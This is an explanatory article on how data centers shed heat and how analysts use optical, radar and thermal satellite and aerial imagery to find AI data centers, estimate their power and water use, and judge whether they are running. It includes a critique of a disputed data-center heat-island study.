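# Observing data-center cooling, water use and waste heat from satellites and aircraft

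## How data centers shed heat, and why people look from above

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. The machinery that removes this heat usually stands on the roof or beside the walls, where satellites and aircraft can photograph it. Analysts use these images to find data centers, estimate their power and water use, and judge whether they are running. Interest in this method has grown as data centers have become larger. The largest ones built for artificial intelligence (AI) now draw over 1,000 megawatts (MW), which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, compares to the power needs of a city like San Diego.

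### Where the electricity goes

Servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Energy demand from AI*. Storage uses about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling ranges from about 7% in an efficient site run by a large cloud company to more than 30% in a less efficient corporate one. The rest goes to lighting, offices and losses in the electrical equipment.

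Nearly every watt that computing equipment consumes ends up as heat, according to *Tech Explainer*, a guide to cooling from the trade publication Data Center Frontier. The equipment does no lasting mechanical work. When a transistor switches, a small charge flows through a resistance and warms it. Cables, power supplies and fans warm up too. A negligible amount of energy leaves as light in optical fibers.

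The heat also has to leave fast. One megawatt released into a hall with 1,000 cubic meters of air would warm that air by almost a degree Celsius every second. Over any period longer than a few minutes, then, heat out equals electricity in. An operator can choose where the heat goes and through what machine, but the only way to have less of it is to draw less electricity. (A site that burns gas to make its own power releases the generators' waste heat as well, and that heat never passes through the cooling equipment.)

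IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment uses, in megawatts (MW). Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power, so a site with 10 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 draws 12 MW. As a rule of thumb, *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes 60–80% of non-IT power to cooling, 15–30% to electrical losses and 5–20% to lighting and other uses. In the example, chillers, fans and pumps would use 1.2–1.6 MW of the 2 MW of non-IT power.

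Published PUE values differ. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate a 2024 average of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment and 1.45 for all US data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI uses a peak PUE, the ratio of total facility power capacity to IT power capacity. Peak PUE is higher than average PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. The 1.145 estimate is also probably optimistic. It comes from a simulation method set out in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025), which assumes that cooling systems run as designed and warns that they rarely do.

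### From the chip to the open air

Heat from an AI chip passes into a metal plate mounted on the chip, then into liquid coolant flowing through the plate. The coolant leaves the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, and transfers the heat to a separate loop of water in a heat exchanger. Pumps push that water to cooling equipment outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, AI sites need liquid cooling because a rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and air cannot carry off that much heat from so small a space. Less dense sites still rely on fans and air conditioning.

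Many data centers use both air and liquid cooling. In the computing center of NLR, a US government energy laboratory, operators require liquid cooling to capture at least 90% of the heat. NLR's *High-Performance Computing Data Center Cooling System Energy Efficiency* describes how the system works. Warm air from the remaining equipment rises into a space above the ceiling, where banks of fans cool it, and a single closed loop of water collects heat from both the air and the liquid cooling. The loop first warms the building's offices and laboratories. Surplus heat goes to a type of dry cooler when the weather is cold enough, and cooling towers remove the rest. A photograph of the towers would not show how often they are used.

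An air-cooled chiller is a large outdoor refrigerator. Cold refrigerant absorbs heat from the data center's cooling water and evaporates, and a compressor squeezes the vapor until it is hotter than the outside air. Fans then pull air across coils of hot refrigerant, which gives up its heat and condenses. The compressor's electricity also becomes heat, so if the chiller uses one joule of electricity to move four joules of heat, it releases five joules into the air. It evaporates no water. From above, the unit looks like a long box with many small fans. Epoch AI counted 24 on each chiller at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory notes that operators favor these chillers where purchase price matters most, where water is scarce or where cooling towers will not fit. They use more electricity than systems with cooling towers.

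A dry cooler cools liquid without refrigeration. Warm liquid runs through coils while fans blow outdoor air over them, which works only when the air is cooler than the liquid. Whether a site needs chillers therefore depends on the temperature of its coolant. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. With water entering the racks at 49 °C, dry coolers alone were enough for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone. With cooling towers, the threshold was 33 °C. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips can be cooled with water at up to 45 °C, and at that temperature dry coolers alone would be enough across 77% of the world's land area.

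Operators may not go that far, since warmer coolant also makes the servers draw more power. But new AI sites could plausibly have far fewer chillers than today's sites. They would not be much harder to spot, because the coils and fans still have to stand in the open air, and a dry cooler can look much like an air-cooled chiller in an overhead image.

Cooling towers work mainly by evaporation. Warm water runs down over a packing material while a large fan draws air through it, and some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Usually a water-cooled chiller sits between the tower and the computer room, though in cool, dry weather the tower can be enough on its own. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, nearly sixty times as much as warming it by 10 °C, so a tower can shed a lot of heat with a few big fans. It also needs a constant supply of water, which is one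 reason some builders now prefer dry and closed-loop systems. Some dry coolers wet the incoming air in hot weather, however, so a yard full of fans and coils does not prove that a site uses no water.

Once-through cooling releases heat into a river, lake or sea instead of the air. Pumps draw in cold water, a heat exchanger warms it, and a pipe returns it. Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2025) describes one of the company's data centers in Toronto, which uses water from the depths of a nearby lake. Because the water warms without evaporating, the flow has to be very large. There may be little to see on land beyond a pump house, and the heat reappears at the outfall, where the water is returned. Epoch AI mentions the method only in a footnote, which notes harm to wildlife and regulation under the US Clean Water Act. The method deserves more attention from anyone looking for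 a facility whose owner wants to avoid having rows of fans on the roof.

The last way to shed heat is to give or sell it to someone who can use it. The usable share depends on the hardware. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (2026) puts the recoverable share at 89% for servers with eight AI chips and 46% for AI servers with none. It counts only heat from liquid-cooled parts running above 60 °C, which a heat pump can then raise to a more useful temperature. Those shares are upper limits, and low demand is likely to limit reuse first. Offices need little heating in July, so a site that warms a neighborhood in winter still needs enough outdoor cooling equipment for the summer. An industrial customer could take heat all year, except when its plant shuts for maintenance.

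Some data centers show little sign of their cooling from above. Epoch AI gives the example of the standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) building, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the biggest cloud companies commonly draw outdoor air straight through the building, with some evaporation to cool it on warm days. Epoch AI expects the AWS design to become less viable as racks grow denser.

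### H100-equivalents and a ladder of sizes

Cooling equipment indicates a data center's power, but people who follow AI mostly want to know its computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. Epoch AI calculates a site's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic by that of one H100 (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second).

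Converting to power takes two steps. An H100 gives off at most about 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the processors, switches and storage around the chip, which makes about 1.27 kW each, or 12.7 MW for 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use 10 MW for the same number. Large sites fall on either side of that rounder figure. From Epoch AI's estimates, IT power per H100-equivalent works out at 1.27 kW for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 0.85 kW for Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. One kilowatt apiece is good enough for a ladder of sizes:

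| H100-equivalents | IT power | Typical cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioners; the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers of the kind that hospitals and hotels use |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Long rows of large units around one or more big buildings |

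The equipment listed for the three smaller size classes comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who relied largely on manufacturers' designs. They treat cooling towers as a sign of a site of 10 MW or more, but not every site that large has them. Abilene, with over 800 MW of IT power, uses air-cooled chillers.

A bigger problem is that newer chips do more computing per watt than the H100, so the heat given off per H100-equivalent falls each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.19 kW to 0.44 kW. The ladder describes hardware from roughly 2023 to 2026, so applying it to a site full of later chips will underestimate the computing inside.

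### Who looks, and what they ask

Researchers want to know how much computing exists and who has it, but companies disclose this only in part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) opened a public database of 13 large US sites for policymakers, investors and academics. The database now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports, based on satellite tracking, that many gas power projects at data centers remain at an early stage.

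Investors care more about dates, because a late data center means late revenue. SemiAnalysis sells companies a model that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. SynMax offers satellite tracking and one or two drone flights a week with heat-sensing cameras, and subscribers can choose the targets, according to its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem*. The Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that several US projects due in 2026 would run more than three months late, which the companies denied, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

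Some people look because they live near a data center. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images of Musk's first Colossus site in Memphis, which revealed that the company, then called xAI, had been running more than 30 gas turbines without permits. County officials said the turbines didn't need permits, then permitted 15 of them in July, according to *A different set of rules* by the news organization Floodlight. Floodlight later filmed turbines running at a second site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has filed a lawsuit concerning 27 turbines there, and its lawyers at Earthjustice show the footage on their page about the case. The turbines are generators rather than cooling equipment, but heat indicates that either kind of machine is running.

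States might one day observe data centers from above to verify limits on AI computing. Some researchers have proposed treaties under which every site above a certain size would be monitored, and somebody would also have to search for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten see satellites as having an advantage because they need no cooperation from the observed country, whereas a government can close its airspace to drones and aircraft. People who think software could come to have experiences that matter morally may also worry that a hidden facility might run large numbers of digital minds.

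Whatever their motive, analysts ask much the same questions in much the same order. They first ask whether a site is a data center or only a warehouse, then how large it is in megawatts of IT power, and then whether it is running. Rooftop equipment shows capacity, but a finished building may still be waiting for its chips, and Epoch AI estimates that even working AI data centers draw on average only 60–80% of the power they could. The next question is how much water the site uses, which depends first on whether its fans belong to cooling towers or chillers. The last is what the search could have missed. An investor with a list of announced projects can mostly ignore that question, but for an inspector checking a limit on computing it is the most important one, and images of known sites cannot answer it.

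## Choosing the images: resolution, wavelength and heat

Analysts need more than one kind of image to answer all their questions about a site. Optical images, which are ordinary photographs from above, show a building's shape and the machinery around it. Thermal images show which surfaces are warm, which helps analysts tell whether the machinery is running. Radar works at night and through cloud but doesn't measure temperature. Sharp images cost more and cover less ground, so it makes sense to start with coarse, free images and buy sharper ones only for places that look promising.

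### Sensors available in late 2026

Revisit time in this table means how often a sensor can image the same place under a clear sky.

| Sensor | Resolution | Revisit time | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, optical | 10 m | About 5 days | Free | In service since 2015 |
| Commercial satellites, optical | About 30 cm | Daily or better, if a customer orders images | $15 to several hundred dollars per km² | Several competing companies |
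| Landsat 8 and 9, thermal | 100 m | 8 days between the two | Free | Launched in 2013 and 2021 |
| ECOSTRESS, thermal | About 70 m | Every few days, at varying hours | Free | Launched to the International Space Station in 2018 for a one-year mission |
| HotSat-2 and HotSat-3, thermal (mid-wave) | 3.5 m | Every few days per satellite, judging by HotSat-2's orbit | By quotation | HotSat-2 in commercial service; HotSat-3 has returned first images |
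| Radar satellites | About 25 cm (commercial); about 20 m (Sentinel-1) | Daily or better (commercial); 6 to 12 days (Sentinel-1) | By quotation; Sentinel-1 is free | Many in orbit, with four more launched in December 2026 |
| Thermal cameras on aircraft and drones | About 10 cm to 1 m | Whenever someone flies | A few thousand dollars for a drone and camera; more for a chartered aircraft | In regular use |

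A hall measuring 100 by 300 meters fills about 300 pixels in an image from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, so a new one is easy to notice. A chiller 12 meters long and 2.5 meters wide covers less than a third of one pixel, so the images are too coarse to examine cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists says that identifying the main parts of a large data center requires a resolution of at least 50 cm, and that the small fans on air-cooled chillers are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm. Cooling towers are easier to identify because their fans are bigger.

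The table's prices for commercial images also come from the Federation of American Scientists. At those prices, an image of one 10 km² campus costs between $150 and several thousand dollars. Imaging all of mainland France once would cost at least $8 million, not including the work of examining the images.

A radar satellite sends out microwaves and records the echoes. Metal and sharp corners return strong echoes, so rows of chillers and transformers stand out. The technology is improving quickly. Jewett (2026), in *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*, reports on the Finnish company's next model, and Wall (2026), in *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit*, describes the December 4 launch of four radar satellites. Radar is most useful for following construction in places that are cloudy for months at a time. It reveals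 little about operation, because a chiller looks much the same in a radar image whether or not it is on.

Free thermal images come from Landsat 8 and 9, which are US government satellites, and ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument. All three are past their design lifetimes, so anyone relying on them in 2027 should first check that they are still collecting data.

The main supplier of sharper thermal images from orbit is SatVu, a British company. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and failed that December, according to eoPortal's catalog entry *HotSat / SatVu*. Customers then had no replacement for more than two years. HotSat-2 launched on March 30, 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's catalog page *Satellite* listed it as operational in July. In an early use described in SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite*, SatVu observed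 heat at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the authorities announced activity there. SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported the first images from HotSat-3 on December 7. Two of a planned seven HotSats were therefore returning images in late 2026.

Other new thermal satellites are poor substitutes so far. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) describes a high-resolution program that Hydrosat was still developing in November for government intelligence customers. ESA's *First light from the Hellenic Fire System* (2026) shows the first image from Greece's four small wildfire-detection satellites. These carry both mid-wave and long-wave sensors, but their pixels are too coarse for a single building.

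Aircraft and drones give by far the sharpest thermal images. A typical drone camera has pixels 12 micrometers apart behind a 9-millimeter lens, so from a height of 100 meters each pixel covers 13 cm of ground, which is fine enough to show which fans on a chiller are warm. Their operators can also choose the hour, wait for clouds to clear and return the next night. But someone has to get close to the site, and the law has to allow the flight.

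### What a thermal camera measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more. Thermal cameras work in two wavelength bands, the mid-wave (about 3 to 5 micrometers) and the long-wave (about 8 to 14), because air is mostly transparent in both, which lets a satellite image the ground. A gas that absorbs little radiation at some wavelength also emits little, so hot air is nearly invisible in these bands.

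An air-cooled chiller puts out mainly hot air, but a thermal image shows only the solid parts that the air has warmed: the fan blades and their guards, the casing, and any coils visible between the blades. The image does not show the warm air rising above the chiller or measure how many megawatts that air carries away. Two chillers with equally warm fans could be shedding quite different amounts of heat if more air passes through one of them.

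Getting from the raw measurement to a temperature takes several steps, which *A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (2026) lays out for Landsat. Software first converts each pixel's raw number into radiance, the amount of radiation arriving at the sensor. It then converts radiance into brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off that much radiation:

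T_B = K₂ / ln(K₁/L + 1)

Here L is the radiance, and K₁ and K₂ are constants for the sensor. The last step corrects for emissivity (ε), which is the radiation a surface gives off as a fraction of what a perfect emitter at the same temperature would give:

T_S = T_B / (1 + (λT_B/ρ) ln ε)

T_S is the surface temperature, λ is the wavelength, ρ is a physical constant (0.0144 meter-kelvins), and all temperatures are in kelvins. Even small errors in emissivity noticeably change the calculated temperature. If the software treats a surface with an emissivity of 0.95 as a perfect emitter, the result at room temperature is about 3 °C too low.

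Concrete, asphalt, paint, plants and water all have emissivities above roughly 0.9. Bare metal can have an emissivity of 0.3 or lower, and it also reflects infrared radiation, usually from a cold sky, so it can look much colder than it is. Under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −23 °C, a metal roof at 27 °C with an emissivity of 0.3 would look like an ordinary surface at about −5 °C in the long-wave band. According to eoPortal, when engineers tested the HotSat camera from a light aircraft at night, some buildings appeared as black shapes, probably because they had metal roofs.

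Landsat processing does not reliably correct for the low emissivity of bare metal. The method in *A Framework* estimates emissivity from how green each pixel is, judged by its red and near-infrared brightness. That works for farmland, but neither bare metal nor concrete is green, so the method is likely to give them similar emissivities. A shiny roof over a server hall may therefore look colder than it is. Painted equipment is much easier to interpret because the camera measures the paint rather than the metal underneath.

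SatVu's product avoids part of the problem by not giving temperatures. Each scene covers about 16 km². SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* describes HotSat-1 images in which zero marks the coldest pixel in the scene and higher numbers mark warmer ones. The same chiller could therefore have different values on two nights just because one image included a cold pond. The safest comparison is within a single image, and the best reference is an idle chiller in the same row that has the same paint and is under the same sky.

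### Sunlight, cloud and the hours of darkness

The sun complicates thermal images in two ways. It heats surfaces, so a dark roof on a summer afternoon can be hotter than any cooling equipment on it. In the mid-wave band, reflected sunlight also adds to the radiation the surface emits.

The second effect depends strongly on wavelength. When the sun is directly overhead, a surface at 27 °C that reflects a tenth of the sunlight sends back about as much sunlight at 3.7 micrometers as it emits itself, ignoring losses in the atmosphere. The reflected sunlight is about 8% as strong as the emission at 4.75 micrometers and less than 0.1% as strong at 11. This is presumably why SatVu uses only the 4.5 to 5 micrometer range by day and widens it to 3.7 to 5 at night. Its daytime images still contain some reflected sunlight, especially from brighter surfaces, while Landsat's long-wave images contain almost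 none.

Despite this drawback, mid-wave satellites have two advantages. They can use smaller telescopes, because for equal sharpness a telescope working at 11 micrometers needs a mirror more than twice as wide as one working at 4.5. Mid-wave radiation also responds more steeply to temperature. Near 27 °C, one extra degree raises emission by about 3.4% at 4.75 micrometers and only 1.5% at 11. A small, cheap satellite can therefore take sharp images with good contrast, provided that its customers are willing to rely mostly on images taken at night.

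Night images also make running equipment easier to distinguish from its surroundings. After sunset, roofs and fields lose heat to the sky, while a running chiller stays warm because it has its own source of heat. Asphalt and water can still produce false signals. Asphalt holds the day's warmth for hours, and small lakes, which cool more slowly than land, were among the brightest areas in the HotSat test flight. The last hours before dawn are usually the best time for imaging.

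However, a satellite's orbit limits when it can take images. Landsat 8 crosses the equator at about 10 a.m. local solar time, according to *From physical surfaces to human-centric heat stress* (2026), and its routine images of most places are taken in daytime. HotSat-2 crosses at noon heading north, according to WMO, so its southbound crossings are near midnight. The space station passes over a given place at varying times of day, so ECOSTRESS, which is mounted on it, takes some images at night, but users can't request a particular time.

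Thick cloud blocks both thermal bands completely. The usual remedy is to discard cloudy pixels and average the rest, which can leave very little data. *From physical surfaces to human-centric heat stress* maps Singapore's temperature in May by pooling Landsat 8 images from three years. The satellite passes over once every 16 days, so three Mays provide only about six passes, before any losses to cloud. Such an average is fine for a climate map but would be a poor way to find out whether a data center was running in a particular week.

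### Why a cooling tower can look cold

Unlike a chiller or dry cooler, a cooling tower can release heat without being hotter than the outside air, because evaporation can cool water below the air temperature. Evaporation can cool the water no further than the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. On a day at 35 °C with 30% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 22 °C. A tower could take in water at 32 °C, return it at 26 °C and blow out damp air at perhaps 29 °C. Its fan and casing would then be cooler than the air around them and far cooler than a sunlit roof, even while the tower released many megawatts of heat.

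Most of that heat leaves in water vapor and does not warm the air much until the vapor condenses, which may happen far away, so a thermal camera pointed at the tower does not detect it. An analyst who expects hot machinery could easily mistake a busy tower for an idle one. The tower is much easier to interpret on a cold night, when its wet parts might be at 15 or 20 °C and everything else near freezing. On such nights the exhaust often forms a visible plume. Water droplets radiate well, unlike clear air, so the plume also appears in the thermal image, though it may hide the fans.

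### Mixed pixels

A pixel records the average radiation from everything inside it. If an object is modestly warmer than its surroundings, it raises the pixel's measured temperature by roughly that difference multiplied by the share of the pixel it fills.

Suppose a cooling array covers 2,000 m² and is 15 °C warmer than its surroundings. A Landsat thermal pixel is 100 meters wide and covers 10,000 m². If the array lies within one pixel, it fills a fifth of it, and the pixel reads about 3 °C warmer. If the array is split evenly among four pixels, each reads only about 0.75 °C warmer. In a HotSat image, where a pixel covers 12.25 m², the same array fills about 160 pixels, nearly all of them 15 °C warmer than the array's surroundings. The analyst can see the shape of the array and might notice that one end is off.

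Landsat does even worse on smaller sites. With 100 m² of equipment, its pixel warms by 0.15 °C, too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation among roofs and parking lots. HotSat would still have eight warm pixels. The 500-meter grid in one of the studies described below would average the large array's 15 °C down to 0.12 °C.

Landsat's thermal data can look sharper than they are because the files come on a 30-meter grid. *30-meter Land Surface Temperature from Landsat via Progressive Self-Training Downscaling* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one of several ways to estimate finer detail. Such methods are useful for studying cities and farmland, but they cannot recover detail that the sensor averaged away. The boundary of a hot spot in a sharpened image is an estimate, so an analyst should not use it to measure a chiller yard.

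Even a clear 3 °C signal has other possible explanations. In a poster for HAQAST, a NASA health and air quality team, Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined Landsat 8 thermal images of the QTS Atlanta 1 data center from January to June 2022. The building was visibly warmer than the structures around it, which they considered helpful for understanding the excess heat it emits. They report no temperatures and don't compare the building with a warehouse of the same size and roof color. Because Landsat's routine images are from daytime, a large dark roof in the sun could look the same with every server off. They plan to follow several data centers over time, which would be a better test.

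### The heat-island dispute

A much larger attempt to find data centers' heat in coarse satellite data made the news in spring 2026. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) argued that data centers create their own version of the urban heat island, the extra warmth of cities compared with the countryside around them.

Marinoni and colleagues used temperature measurements from MODIS, an instrument on two NASA satellites. MODIS temperatures normally come on a grid of 1 km squares with many gaps from cloud, as *Fully Bayesian inference for spatiotemporal data with the multi-resolution approximation* (2020) explains. They used a reconstructed version with 500-meter squares, covering 2004 to 2024. From a list of more than 11,000 data centers, they kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas, to avoid confusing the data centers' heat with heat from factories, roads and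 homes. They removed seasonal changes and outliers, then subtracted each site's average temperature over the five years before it opened from its temperature afterward.

The average rise was 2.07 °C, with a range of 0.3 to 9.1 °C. The average barely changed whether the baseline was one year or ten. The warming appeared to extend 10 km from the sites and was still 1 °C at 4.5 km. About 343 million people live within that 10 km radius. Rogelberg (2026) reported these figures in Fortune, in *Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures*. In August, CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* reported that researchers thought residents of Slough, which has a large cluster of data centers, were probably feeling the heat.

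The study's greatest weakness is that it compares each site only with its own past and has no control sites, such as new warehouses or untouched fields nearby. By the time a data center opens, construction has replaced soil and plants with roofs and pavement. A before-and-after difference therefore includes the effects of that construction and of anything else built in the area.

The minimum is also strange. Weather alone can easily make a month a degree warmer or cooler than the five-year average, so among thousands of sites, some should have been cooler than their baseline in the month they opened. Marinoni and colleagues report none. This suggests that the processing, rather than anything on the ground, may have produced part of the rise.

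The reported warming would also require far more heat than most of the sites release. Spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 km (314 km²), 100 MW comes to about 0.3 watts per square meter, while sunlight averaged over day and night supplies roughly 200. A surface near room temperature radiates about 6 extra watts per square meter for each degree Celsius it warms. So even if all of the 100 MW went into the ground and could leave only as radiation, the ground would warm by about 0.05 °C. The reported pattern averages roughly 0.6 °C over the circle once the fall with distance is included, which would take at least 1,200 MW. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, a critique from the industry body Uptime Institute, puts most of the sites at 10 to 20 MW and adds that data centers power up gradually, which does not fit a sudden jump at opening.

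This arithmetic rules out waste heat as the cause of warming across a whole district, but not right next to the building. Within a single 500-meter square, 100 MW is 400 watts per square meter, more than the average sunlight. Most of that heat blows away, however. A wind of 5 meters per second passing through a space 500 meters wide and 50 meters high could carry off 100 MW while warming by only about 0.7 °C.

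A second study, published in *Environmental Research Letters* in November 2026, tested the claim with a better design. A team led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation used 13 years of thermal satellite images to study 12 data centers near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025. They compared the data centers with control sites and analyzed day and night separately. Harper (2026) summarizes the study for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*.

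By day, the ground at the sites became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler after the data centers opened. The team attributes this to modern roofs, which reflect more sunlight than the cropland and open fields they replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to detect, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and warming across the whole cluster stayed below 0.3 °C. In tests in dry and continental climates, the team found warming at night, but it began during construction, before any servers were running. They also calculated that the temperature rises in the earlier study would need 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities could release. The rough estimate above, 12 times for a 100 MW site, falls within that range.

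Twelve sites in one humid region are a small sample, and replacing pale desert with a white roof would not cool the ground in the same way. But the controls, the night measurements and the timing address the question the larger study left open. Marinoni and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. On present evidence, waste heat from data centers very probably does not warm the land for kilometers around.

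The cause of the 2 °C rise is less clear. Judge attributes it to concrete roofs and parking lots, which absorb sunlight, but new data centers near Tokyo had a cooling effect by day. Both findings could be right, since the result depends on the color of the roof and on what was there before. The people in Slough may also be right, because they feel the air, while satellites measure surfaces. Harper reports that air can warm by up to 1 °C within a few hundred meters of concentrated cooling vents in dry climates, which is close to what the wind calculation gives for a 100 MW site.

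The daytime cooling is the most useful result for someone searching for data centers. The building in Atlanta looked warmer than its surroundings, but the data centers near Tokyo made the ground cooler. A search for warm spots in coarse daytime images might have flagged the fields around Tokyo and missed the data centers.

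## Finding a site and following its construction

Analysts usually begin a search with documents, because coarse thermal images are a poor starting point. A news story or a permit narrows the area to a county or a business park. Free images with 10-meter pixels then show where builders have recently cleared land, and commercial images with 30 to 50 cm pixels show what they have put there.

### From a lead to a confirmed site

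Epoch AI collects leads from company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media. The New York Times, for example, alerted it to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Directories can supply many leads at once. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) counts 2,132 data centers operating in the contiguous United States between September 2023 and August 2024. The list came from websites and from Baxtel, a company that sells data on the industry, and was then checked against satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists warns that directories vary in completeness, and a search that starts from them will have the same gaps.

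The Mississippi lead pointed to Madison County, which covers about 1,900 km². Sharp commercial images of the whole county would cost at least $28,000. Epoch AI instead searched a large part of the county in Google Earth, which is free, and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. A closer look showed buildings that could be data centers. Epoch AI then compared a sharp image of them with an Amazon data center in Indiana that it had already identified, and the buildings matched.

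Google Earth's images can be out of date, so Sentinel-2 is the better source for recent land clearing. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a training webinar, presents a free script that downloads Sentinel-2 images of the same square of land from two periods. The user enters the coordinates, the dates and the size of the square. Each run takes three to five minutes. Covering Madison County would take about 53 squares at 6 km a side, or an afternoon of runs.

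Software can do part of the looking too. Plants absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so analysts use a vegetation index:

NDVI = (N − R) / (N + R)

N and R are a pixel's brightness in near-infrared and red. The index is high for woods and growing crops and low for bare soil, so a sharp drop between two dates suggests clearing. Both dates should fall in the same season, because a harvested field can look as bare as a building site. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov uses a season-controlled version to measure the vegetation that construction removed. The index is of little use in deserts, which have hardly any vegetation to lose. It also can't distinguish land cleared for a data center from land cleared for a warehouse or a housing estate.

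When images are inconclusive, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for permits, which often give a precise address. A published plan can also show where each building should appear. The Center for Progressive Reform demonstrates this with a drawing of a proposed data center in North Carolina, which includes a highway, a property line, a scale and what looks like a stream. Mapping software stretches the drawing until these features line up with the map.

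Madison County was a fairly easy case. Amazon had announced a $10 billion investment there in 2024, so the owner and county were public knowledge, and the company reuses its building designs. The sites are also very large. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* puts one campus at 284 MW of IT power in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* puts another at 228 MW.

New Albany, Ohio, is better evidence that an analyst can recognize a data center without a lead. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park there, Epoch AI came across AWS and Microsoft sites. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large sites from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Neither the Mississippi find nor the Ohio one really tests that doubt, since Epoch AI already had a good idea of where to look. In Ohio, it was searching a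 business park that already attracts data centers.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data halls and warehouses both have large, flat, usually pale roofs. To identify a data center, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. The fans on the cooling units sometimes appear as dark holes. The generators are rectangular units in a row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. The Federation of American Scientists says the generators have no visible fans, which helps distinguish them from chillers. It adds that a large building with only trucks or loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

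Each of these features is common on its own. After a 2022 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in Napa County, California, health investigators had to find every nearby cooling tower, since the towers can spread the bacteria. *Large Community Outbreak of Legionnaires Disease Potentially Associated with a Cooling Tower* describes how they used aerial images, site visits and calls to businesses and maintenance companies to find seven towers within a mile of the center of the cluster. Hospitals have chillers and backup generators, and many factories have substations. Few buildings other than data centers need all three on a large scale, though a semiconductor factory might.

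Another useful clue is how much cooling a building has for its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government survey in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 m² had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 m², and a row of cooling towers that would be normal beside a shopping mall would be odd beside a building that small.

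The features also vary by country. Substations in the United States usually stand in the open and look like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China, Epoch AI notes, a rectangular building often covers the substation, though cables still come out of it. The Federation of American Scientists also reports indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which may be easier to keep cool. An analyst who has learned from American sites could mistake an indoor substation for an office or a small warehouse. An analyst could also wrongly assume that a substation serves the large building next to it.

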